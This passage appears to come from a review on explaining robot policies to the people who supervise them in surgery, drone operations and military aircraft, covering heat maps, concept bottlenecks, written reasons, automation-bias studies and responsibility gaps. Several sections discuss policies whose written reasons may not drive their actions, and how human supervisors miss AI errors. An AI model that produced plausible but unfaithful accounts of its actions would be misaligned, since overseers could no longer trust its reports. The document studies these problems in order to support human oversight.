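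Before the network can be trained, experts have to label every concept in the training images. The list of concepts also limits what the policy can take into account, and it may not include, for example, a metal clip left over from an earlier operation. If engineers train both parts of the network together, the exact scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. The second part of the network might then use a score of 0.30 as more than a sign of "probably not cleared".

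Two recent surgical robots have something like a bottleneck, and they show how much it matters how the parts of a policy are connected. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues trained a robot to hold the bowel taut for a surgeon. One part of their policy estimates the probability of each phase of the task, such as "hold" or "retract", and a separate small network proposes a movement for each phase. The policy averages the proposals, weighting each by the probability of its phase. If it gives 90% to "hold", which proposes no movement, and 10% to "retract", which proposes 5 millimetres, the instrument moves half a millimetre. The phase estimate helps to determine the movement directly, so displaying it would give the surgeon faithful information, though not the reason for the estimate.

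Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that steers the endoscope, described in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*. Their network outputs a named camera strategy and a direction of movement. In tests on phantoms and pig tissue, the robot kept the view 35% better centred than junior surgeons did. But the published diagram shows the strategy and the direction as parallel outputs. Training them together encourages them to agree but doesn't force the direction to depend on the strategy. The strategy would therefore usually give a surgeon a plausible reason for a movement, but the surgeon could not be sure it was the actual reason.

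### SRT-H and layered control

In a layered system, an upper policy decides what to do next and a lower policy works out the movements. The best-known surgical example is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Johns Hopkins University. Its upper policy gives instructions in words. Some name the next task, and others, along the lines of "move the left arm further right", correct a mistake the lower policy is making. The lower policy uses the instruction and the camera images to produce the instruments' path.

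The team trained SRT-H on videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from dead pigs, with captions for each of 17 steps, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting, according to Periop Leader (2025). SRT-H then completed the steps without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which were used in its training. It also coped with changes to its starting position and with blood-like dyes that altered the look of the tissue, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. It was slower than a human surgeon. By Mazza and colleagues' count, it also needed about 16,000 demonstrations, compared with fewer than 150 for their own simpler task.

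The instruction could help a supervisor because it comes before the movement and helps to cause it, so a surgeon who saw "clip the left tube" on the screen would have a chance to object. Generating it takes no extra computation, since the robot needs it to operate.

From the instruction, the surgeon would learn that the robot is about to clip the left tube, but still not why the upper level chose that tube, and that reasoning is the part most likely to be mistaken. The lower level may also fail to follow the instruction. The corrective instructions exist because the lower level sometimes goes wrong, and it could make an error in the last few millimetres even when the instruction is sensible.

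*MedVLA* (2026) describes another layered medical robot, with a verification stage between reasoning and movement. Its upper level receives the robot's current state along with the image, so it can consider what the robot can do at that moment as well as what is in view. Rather than try to recover from an uncertain state, the robot halts and hands control to the operator. This design is cautious, but it makes the explanation more urgent because the surgeon takes over when the robot's state is unclear.

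### Policies that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, one word or part of a word at a time, as a description of the scene and a plan. They then compute the movement with that text as an additional input.

Sentences are easier for the operator to follow than a coloured map, but they take longer to produce. Mazza and colleagues ran three kinds of policy on the same model of graphics card. A compact surgical policy produced 27 outputs a second, or one every 37 milliseconds. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, managed 10 and 3.3 a second. Neither of these two models was writing out reasons, so their rates cover only movements. If a model also had to write 60 tokens at 20 milliseconds each (made-up but typical figures), the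 text would add 1.2 seconds, in which a drone at 10 metres a second flies 12 metres.

Shorter texts and faster hardware greatly reduce the delay. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its driving model Alpamayo-R1 wrote a brief reason and planned a path in 99 milliseconds on a test car. At that speed, the operator takes much longer to read the explanation than the model takes to write it. Designers can also have the model write only when its plan changes, or let it finish the text while a faster controller keeps the robot steady.

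A more basic obstacle in surgery is that, with so little data to train on, the policies that can explain themselves in sentences are currently the least able to operate. Both general-purpose models that Mazza and colleagues tested failed all 20 attempts at the bowel task, and SmolVLA made movements that the researchers call erratic and dangerous. The compact policy succeeded in 10 attempts without the phase estimate and in 17 with it.

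### Whether the stated reasons drive the action

A written reason is useful for oversight only if the action depends on it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tested this on a simulated robot arm. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the instruction, so the policy went after the wrong object. They then kept the bad instruction but replaced the policy's reasoning with the text it would have written for the correct instruction. In this preregistered test, the replacement recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. The arm's actions clearly depended on the text for that policy and those tasks.

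Across 40 tasks, however, corrupting the text hurt performance most where the same scene could call for several different tasks and only language determined the goal. The policy could largely manage without the text when the image made the task obvious. This may often be true in surgery, where a half-clipped duct shows fairly plainly what comes next. A surgical policy could then learn to act from the image and write an accurate commentary that has little influence on its movements.

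*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the policy used in those tests, found that the way engineers train the reasoning makes a large difference. When the researchers trained a policy only to imitate examples of good reasoning and then changed how the robot's movements played out, its success rate fell by 32.0 points. The rate fell by 31.6 points for a policy with no reasoning, so the reasoning text had made no visible difference. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the reasoning and the movements together when the task succeeds.

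This makes the text useful to the robot, which is not quite what a supervisor needs. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functionality (whether reasoning improves performance) from faithfulness, and observe that most training methods have aimed at functionality. A policy might perform better because writing a long text gives it more computation, whatever the text says. Foutter and colleagues add that researchers who do consider faithfulness usually check only that the action is broadly consistent with the text.

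*Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on that consistency. It defines a gap between the plan a robot writes and the physical outcome of its movements, and tries to close that gap while the robot runs. The software generates several candidate movements, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one whose predicted outcome best matches the written plan. This makes the text a more reliable forecast for the operator, but not a better account of why the robot formed the plan.

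Karnik and colleagues work on the text itself. They trained a second model, TRUST, to predict from the image and the reasoning so far whether the finished reasoning will be correct, so that the software can steer it before it is complete. But their cream-cheese example showed that correcting a false statement does not always change what the arm does. An operator who edits the text could easily believe that the problem is solved.

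### Tests of heat maps

Researchers have tested heat maps for longer than written reasons. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Since a network with random weights has learned nothing, a faithful map ought to change drastically. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, another popular method at the time, barely changed and looked much like the output of a program that traces edges. People had presumably found them convincing because they outlined the objects in the image.

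Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues used a harder test: they blanked out the pixels that each method ranked as most important, retrained the network without them, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. In 2021, Arun and colleagues examined eight methods in medical imaging, and every one failed at least one of their criteria for trustworthiness.

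Heat maps can still be useful to developers, who have time to look at thousands of them. *SurgXBench* (Cheng and Zhao, 2026) visualised the attention of AI models that interpret surgical images, including ones trained specially for surgery. The models often relied on weak contextual cues instead of clinically meaningful evidence. A pattern across many images is a good reason to retrain a model, even if a few of the maps are misleading, but a surgeon looking at one map during an operation has no others to check it against.

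### Explanations in unfamiliar situations

An operator most needs an explanation when the robot meets something its training did not cover, but most of these methods are likely to get worse then, for different reasons.

A gradient map is calculated directly from the policy, so the calculation is correct for any image, but the map may not mean the same thing in a new situation. A grid that responded to duct walls in ordinary tissue might respond to scar tissue in a patient who has had surgery before, and the map would light up in the same way. FastSHAP's explainer and the linear model tree are less reliable in new situations, because each is an approximation that engineers fitted to past data. The policy may be wrong, and the approximation may also be wrong about the policy. Written reasons add another problem, because a model can produce fluent sentences about a scene it has completely misread.

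In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared chest X-ray heat maps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located abnormalities significantly less well than people did, and Grad-CAM's maps were worse when the network was less confident. The comparison can't show whether the maps were unfaithful to the network, because a map that misses the abnormality could be correctly showing that the network responded to the wrong place. In that case, the map would give a supervisor a useful warning.

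Software can check a stand-in model such as the tree with little computation by comparing its action with the network's at every step. If the network commands a thruster force of 60 and the tree outputs 20, the tree is not describing the network at that moment, and the display should withhold the explanation. The operator would see the blank space and know that something unusual is going on. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models can compute the same number in different ways.

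Readable intermediate steps make a policy's mistakes easier to catch. If a bottleneck policy misclassifies scar tissue as a duct, it will display "duct", and the surgeon can catch the mistake by looking at the tissue, as with the drone that mistook a ball for a person.

### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, engineers should build interpretable models rather than explain black boxes, because a separate explanation must be wrong some of the time. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Because some explanations are wrong, the user cannot tell which ones to believe.

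Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. One example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin contends that this happens often when the inputs are few and meaningful, and that the black box then brings no benefit.

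The docking policy tests this argument in practice. If a linear model tree imitates the network closely enough for its explanations to be trustworthy, the tree could presumably dock the vessel itself. But the tree is also complex, with five formulas of nine numbers in each of 312 leaves, or about 14,000 numbers, compared with roughly 166,000 in the network. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that larger trees are much harder to read as a whole. A sailor can follow the one leaf that applies now, which is enough to supervise the docking but not nearly enough to understand the policy.

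The usual reply to Rudin is that courts work from short tables of data, while robots work from raw video. Nobody has written a short list of rules that finds a bile duct in 184,320 numbers, and there is no sign that anyone will. The reply seems right about perception. Rudin accepts deep networks for images and has helped develop some that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of training images. These justifications are more informative than a heat map, although the network's measure of similarity remains opaque.

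The reply is much weaker for the steps after perception. Once a network has labelled the duct, the artery and the instruments, the system could use those labels to decide where to clip, in a form that a surgeon can inspect. A drone's planner can work from a map of distances, and many of a wingman's decisions start from a fairly short list of positions, speeds and threats. In these cases, engineers who choose a single opaque policy ought to show that it performs better. Mazza and colleagues' policy instead did better with the readable phase estimate than without it, although they compared the two on only one task, and 20 attempts each is a small sample.

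Dividing the system in this way doesn't prevent perception errors. A robot following a readable rule will still clip the wrong duct if the label is wrong. But the division does narrow the surgeon's job to checking a label against a picture, which a person can sometimes do in a second or two.

The table compares the methods on the computational demands estimated above. The ratings for the three settings are judgements, because hardly any studies have tested the methods directly on these kinds of robots.

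| Method | Added time per explanation | Faithfulness | Surgery | Drones | AI wingmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat map | About 10 ms | Depends on the network, but shows where and not why | Fair, for raising doubts during a pause | Fair, if the operator is watching the video | Poor for tactical data |
| Sampled Shapley values | 1 to 10 s | Good in principle, distorted by hidden patches | Only before a planned pause | Only while hovering | Possible for routes planned minutes ahead |
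| FastSHAP | About 5 ms, after training a second network | Approximate, with errors that are hard to detect | Fair | Fair | Fair, but needs retraining after updates |
| Linear model tree | Very little; 0.04 to 0.2 s for a counterfactual | Approximate, but software can check it against the network | Poor for video | Good for a planner with few inputs | Good for tactics with few inputs |
| Concept bottleneck or layered policy | Almost none | Good for the readable step, if the action depends on it | Good, especially before clipping or cutting | Good | Good for tactics, too slow to read in close manoeuvres |
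| Written reasons | About 0.1 s to more than 1 s | Varies with the policy and the statement | Promising before irreversible steps, but the policies are not yet capable enough | Fair, if very short | Fair for changes of route |

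## Whether explanations help people catch a robot's mistakes

In a 2026 study in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais and colleagues tested 19 surgeons using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Simulated AI overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted wrong overlays in 43 of 71 cases (60.6%) and correct ones 76.9% of the time, according to STITCHES's summary for surgeons, *The surgeon in the loop* (2026).

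These percentages imply about 160 cases with a correct overlay. A surgeon who accepted everything without looking would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the real surgeons. That comparison is a little unfair to the real surgeons, because it treats refusing a good incision as seriously as accepting a bad one. They refused 28 wrong incisions that blind acceptance would have let through.

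STITCHES mentions overlays but no explanations for them, so its result is best read as showing how well surgeons check unexplained suggestions. Still frames also make checking harder than it would be in an operation, where a surgeon can move the camera or pull on tissue to see what it is attached to. On the other hand, nearly a third of the overlays were wrong. A commercial product would presumably be wrong much less often, which would give its users less reason to stay alert.

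### Measuring success

An explanation helps supervision if operators stop more of the robot's wrong actions without stopping more of its right ones. Suppose that without explanations, operators stop 40% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones, which is roughly what the surgeons did. If these figures rise to 55% and 40% with explanations, the explanations have only made operators warier. Operators could have got the same result by randomly stopping a quarter of the actions they would otherwise have allowed. If the figures become 60% and 20%, the explanations have helped operators tell right actions from wrong ones.

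Trust ratings don't measure how well people catch a robot's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise the person's accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) lists several experiments with this pattern. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. A robot's supervisor needs a different kind of improvement, because the supervisor is there to catch the robot's mistakes.

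### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* avoided this problem by using tasks on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews consisted of highlights on the words or phrases that supported the answer.

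On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the average hid these opposite effects.

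Better explanations, which one of the researchers wrote by hand, did not solve this. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

The researchers also tried showing people the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain AI less often, but their final answers were no more accurate overall, possibly because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. A robot's operator may have an easier task if the robot can pause safely, because doubt alone is then enough reason to stop it, and the operator can work out the right action afterwards.

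The participants were online workers reading short texts, so the results may not carry over to surgeons. But there is some evidence that surgeons are also vulnerable to plausible reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons assessed how five language models handled 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The models scored 0.920 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.507 for patient safety. After seeing experts' reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction, which means they had missed flaws about three times as often as they had objected to something sound.

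A breast-screening study tested heat maps more directly. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the readers often followed the wrong advice, and its headline describes AI as able to make an error "more persuasive". Because there were six readers and the heat maps always came last, it would be hard to separate the effect of the maps from that of practice.

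### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. To check an AI's written argument about a passage, for example, someone has to read both the passage and the argument. Many people just accept the answer instead.

The idea can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking is worth the effort when

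p × L > c

An explanation can encourage people to check a robot's work by making checking easier. It makes little difference when the task is so easy that people would check anyway, or when the explanation is hard to follow.

The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the version with explanations, a highlighted line showed the AI's route to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line instead of solving the maze.

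| What the researchers varied | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, 10 × 10 maze | No clear difference from no explanation |
| Highlighted route, 25 × 25 maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, 50 × 50 maze | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Route in words ("left, up, right…") | No clear difference from no explanation |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after crossing a wall | No wrong answers accepted, but only 15 people saw this version |
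| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Fewer wrong answers accepted |

In the largest mazes, the highlighted route also raised people's overall accuracy. This suggests that they were not simply rejecting more of everything, so the explanation met the test described above. This is one of the clearest positive results in this literature.

The mazes were favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with one that visibly exposed the error. Robots may be less favourable, since a neural network's explanation need not expose its errors. A heat map can highlight the right tube while the policy misidentifies it. The blue line is an even more special case, because software that can detect a route crossing a wall could reject the answer without asking a person. Nobody has equally reliable software for detecting that a robot has chosen the wrong duct.

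Still, the effort of checking helps explain several results. In the planning study by Mercado and colleagues, described earlier, showing a program's reasoning led people to reject more bad advice and accept more good advice. Making a plan for several vehicles takes a while, whereas noticing one mistaken assumption in a finished plan can be quick. The same reasoning favours explanations that point to something the operator can see. A surgeon can easily check the label "cystic duct" if the anatomy is clear, but if scar tissue hides the duct, checking may require dissecting more tissue, which is much of the work the robot was supposed to do.

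The inequality also shows why supervising a very reliable robot is difficult. Suppose a mistake wastes ten minutes. If the robot is wrong one time in five, each check saves two minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in 10,000, each check saves 0.06 seconds, so a three-second check isn't worth making. In surgery, a mistake does far more harm than a ten-minute delay, so the surgeon has good reason to check even a robot this reliable. But every check takes effort, and the surgeon may go a year without catching a mistake.

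### Experts and time pressure

Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall but also produced an automation bias rate of 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement.

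This figure measures something different from the surgeons' 60.6%, which looks far worse. Morais and colleagues counted every acceptance of a wrong overlay, which may include cases where the surgeon would have cut in the same wrong place without advice. The pathology figure excludes such cases, so it better measures the harm the advice itself did.

Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn the pathologists' judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Their estimates also moved further towards the AI's. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the AI's advice.

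The experiment did not test explanations. If people check only when it seems worth the effort, though, time pressure should make explanations less helpful, because each second spent checking is harder to spare.

### Supervising several drones

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested explanations in a setting much closer to real supervision. Their 78 online participants each watched one recording, about 90 seconds long, of a simulated search mission, and seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings. In three of them, a drone reported something that was not there. The researchers paused each recording after a drone gave an explanation and asked viewers what was happening.

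| What the drones reported | Online viewers' correct answers about the mission | Median workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One false sighting of a person | 23% | 66 |
| One real patch of mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one false, with short messages | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two events, one false, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two events, both real | 49% | 74 |

Five of the seven experienced participants also believed the false sighting. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. That may be true, but their experiment can't show it because there were no recordings without explanations for comparison. The first two rows also involve different tasks. Ten of the online viewers who saw the false sighting commented that objects in the video were hard to recognise, so some of them may have accepted the sighting because they couldn't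 see well enough to reject it.

When there was one event, more than 80% of the online viewers either looked at the drone's video or said they had wanted to. With two events at once, only about 20% looked at both videos. Checking took more effort then, because viewers had to match each drone on the map to its video by colour and switch between them while the mission continued. One complained of missing things while looking from the map to the video.

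Viewers reported the lowest workload in the recording they understood worst. People who miss a mistake don't necessarily find the task hard, so a designer who judged these displays by how comfortable viewers felt would have been falsely reassured about the most dangerous one.

To avoid overloading people, the display showed a detailed explanation, including frames from the drone's video, only when the drone's confidence was low. When confidence was high, the operator got a short message and a coloured border. This design could backfire because the operator gets the least evidence to check when the drone is confident but wrong, and networks are often confident about inputs unlike their training data.

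A direct request for help worked better. In the last recording, one drone's command to return to its launch point failed, and the display showed a blinking controller with the words "Needs Manual control". Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. Such an alert depends on the drone detecting the problem, so it would not have helped with the false sighting, where the drone couldn't detect that the person it was following did not exist.

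### Pilots and AI wingmen

A fighter pilot directing wingmen has to supervise several aircraft while flying another. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official in the US Air Force, told a conference in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft are connected. According to Trevithick, Cropsey said mental workload was already overwhelming operators, and he wanted the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone.

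The phone comparison describes a control interface well, but it describes supervision less well. A phone hides its workings because its user almost never needs to question them. A pilot who has to notice that a wingman is following the wrong aircraft needs at least some of what a simple display leaves out. Designers have to choose which few facts to keep. In the drone study, people could correctly report roughly four details of what the drones were doing and why, however many events there were, and the researchers suggested limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. That number comes from short recordings rather than cockpits, but two facts about each of three wingmen would already exceed it.

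Much of the military discussion is about trust. Defense News reported in July 2026 that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to building trust between operators and AI wingmen. In Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Michael Hiatt of the defence company Epirus says of anti-drone weapons that someone with only seconds to respond to an attack has to trust the system enough to press the button.

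Trust in this sense is a willingness to act quickly, and a pilot can have it without being able to recognise a mistake. Simulators can teach both trust and the ability to spot mistakes if the simulated wingman sometimes fails. A pilot who has flown 50 missions with a flawless simulated wingman has learned to rely on it but has not practised catching errors. Cropsey also favours doing trial and error in the virtual world first.

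Flight tests so far have mainly shown that pilots can direct AI wingmen. An experiment to test how well pilots supervise them would insert faults into a wingman's behaviour, then count how many faults the pilots caught and how many sound manoeuvres they cancelled, with and without the wingman's reasons on the display.

*AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* (2023), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes Air-Guardian, which uses a heat map in the cockpit for a different purpose, to decide whether the pilot or the computer steers. It tracks the pilot's eyes and compares where they are looking with a heat map of what most influences its own network. The pilot steers if the two match, and the computer takes over if the pilot seems to have missed something. MIT reports that in field tests the system made flights less risky and reached more of the target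 points, but gives no figures.

Air-Guardian shows that a heat map can be useful without anyone reading it, which avoids the problem of reading time. It does not test whether explanations help pilots catch the computer's errors, because the computer uses the map and supervises the pilot. Rare failures are also a difficulty, because when the pilot and the network attend to different things, the mismatch does not show which of them is wrong. If the network is responding to a reflection and the pilot is watching a real aircraft, giving control to the computer would be a mistake. Some feedback on the design suggested that a bar or similar indicator might make it clearer when the computer has taken control.

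### Fading attention and skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited studies suggesting that even a motivated person cannot keep their visual attention on an uneventful source for more than about half an hour, and a gallbladder removal often takes longer than that.

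The second irony is that as the robot improves, its operator gets less practice at doing the task by hand and becomes worse at it, but still has to take over in unusual conditions, when the task requires the most skill. Explanations don't prevent this loss of skill. A surgeon who understands that the robot is about to cut the wrong duct can press stop, but still has to finish the operation by hand.

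*The digital scalpel* expects surgery to follow aviation, where pilots who rely heavily on autopilots lose some manual skill and situational awareness. It asks whether surgeons will still be able to identify anatomy if AI always does it for them. This is a forecast, since no surgeon has yet spent years supervising a learned policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing for skill loss by taking the guidance away and seeing whether trainees still perform well. It adds that trainees risk losing skill when AI replaces their reasoning, but not necessarily when AI supports it.

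Loss of attention is easier to measure, and it can happen within a single case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly indicated that some images with cancer were clear. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The AI's answer had influenced where they looked, so many of them probably never weighed the evidence.

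This is a serious problem for using explanations as a safeguard. If a robot fails to detect an artery, a surgeon who has come to rely on its display may not look for one. An explanation makes the items it mentions easier to check, but it can also draw attention away from everything else. A supervisor who misses such an error, or one like those alleged in the TruDi reports, may also get the blame for it.

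### Remedies with some evidence

There is little evidence that operators benefit from studying how their robot fails. In Narayan (2025), *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 39 people learned to predict how two simulated robots would move around a grid. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud when the detour was short enough. A control group practised predicting the route, a second group also had to explain each prediction, and a third had to say what was wrong with an incorrect route before making a prediction.

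The three groups did not differ significantly, straight afterwards or on a second test about a day later. Both groups that wrote explanations improved between the tests while the control group got slightly worse, but only 30 people came back for the second test and this difference wasn't significant either. The wrong routes were mistakes that earlier learners had made about the robot, which would never have taken those routes. The experiment therefore tested a way of teaching people what a working robot does. It did not test whether studying a robot's real failures helps people catch new ones, which is probably the more important question.

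In the book-review task in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, while in the other two tasks they made people less accurate in such cases. Most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The researchers suspect that seeing clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. Operators could safely get similar feedback in a simulator.

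General training about AI appears to be insufficient to prevent automation bias. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases, and those physicians still showed automation bias. Since everyone in the trial had received the training, it can't show whether the training reduced the bias.

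One possible design that Kong and colleagues list keeps the main display simple and lets the operator call up explanations. The drone study tentatively supports short alerts, since more people understood both drones when the messages were short. Providing detail only on request is more doubtful, because an operator has to suspect a problem before asking, and automation bias is largely a failure to suspect one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang made their drones' explanations appear automatically because their missions were too urgent to rely on people asking.

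A reasonable compromise would be to show one checkable fact automatically, with the picture that supports it. For the false sighting, the display would show "person detected" beside an enlarged frame of the object. The operator could check the claim with little more than a glance, without having to ask for anything or find the right video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang moved video frames into the explanation box for this reason, after a student suggested bringing the camera view to the user's attention.

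If people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer cannot steer where they look. Requiring this is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before accepting advice. Another makes the user wait before the explanation appears. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of correct advice. This is only a partial success if the goal is to tell good actions from bad, though it may be worthwhile where a wrong action does much more harm than a delay.

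Answering before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing the advice straight away with showing it only after the person had answered. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice straight away were significantly faster. Over-reliance among those who answered first rose marginally under time pressure, so the method may also work less well when people are rushed. The researchers caution that the result probably depends on how much of the pressure fell on each step. After working under time pressure once, people kept performing in much the same way when it was lifted, which suggests that operators trained in a constant hurry might keep the habits they formed.

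No operator could judge every movement in advance, but the method could suit the few steps that cannot be undone. Before a robot places a clip, the surgeon could touch the cystic duct on the screen, and the robot would show its own choice only afterwards. If the two locations differed, the robot would not move. This would take the surgeon a few seconds per clip, and having to keep identifying the anatomy should also help preserve that skill. The method would not catch a mistake that the surgeon and the robot both make, as they might if a duct is in an unusual place.

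## The ethical argument for keeping a person able to intervene

People who supervise machines miss many of their mistakes, as the experiments on over-reliance found. An engineer might conclude that it would be better to improve the robot and leave the supervisor out. Those who resist this conclusion usually appeal to responsibility as well as safety, in an argument with four premises:

1. When a robot does serious harm, someone must be answerable for it.
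2. Nobody can fairly answer for the harm unless they had control over the robot.
3. Having control means having the power to intervene while the robot acts.
4. Intervening well takes a timely understanding of what the robot is doing and why.

All four claims are open to dispute, but if they are true, a robot that can do serious harm needs an operator who can step in and who gets explanations early enough to use them.

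### Someone must answer for serious harm

People are normally responsible for what they control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users can control a product because they know how it is supposed to behave, and they lose that knowledge when a machine keeps learning while it works.

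Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator never ordered it to go there. The programmer can argue that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading experience itself, on Mars. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

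Surgical policies such as SRT-H do not fit this description well. Engineers fix the weights before the operation, so they can test the exact policy that will operate. But they still cannot predict everything it will do, because testing misses many rare situations.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the problem to war, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The designers could not predict the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. But Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people when nobody can be held responsible would treat them "like vermin", and their families are entitled to learn who was responsible and why. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

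Several philosophers deny that there is any such responsibility gap. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that the adults who armed the child soldiers are clearly responsible for what the children do. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, adds the case of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. If it injures a bystander, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. A gap could therefore arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs thinks it would do little damage there because careless people would still face blame and punishment.

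Some harms may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. If the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, if regulators accept a surgical robot's low failure rate because the robot is worth having overall, and a patient is then harmed by one of those failures, the manufacturer may owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

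The patient's family might still want someone to explain what happened, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that they have a right to an explanation. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child in an accident that was not the driver's fault. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and deny any connection to it. Kiener holds that anyone who helps to cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, even if they were not at fault. After an accident with an autonomous vehicle, this could include its engineers, testers and users, and the regulators who dealt with it, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

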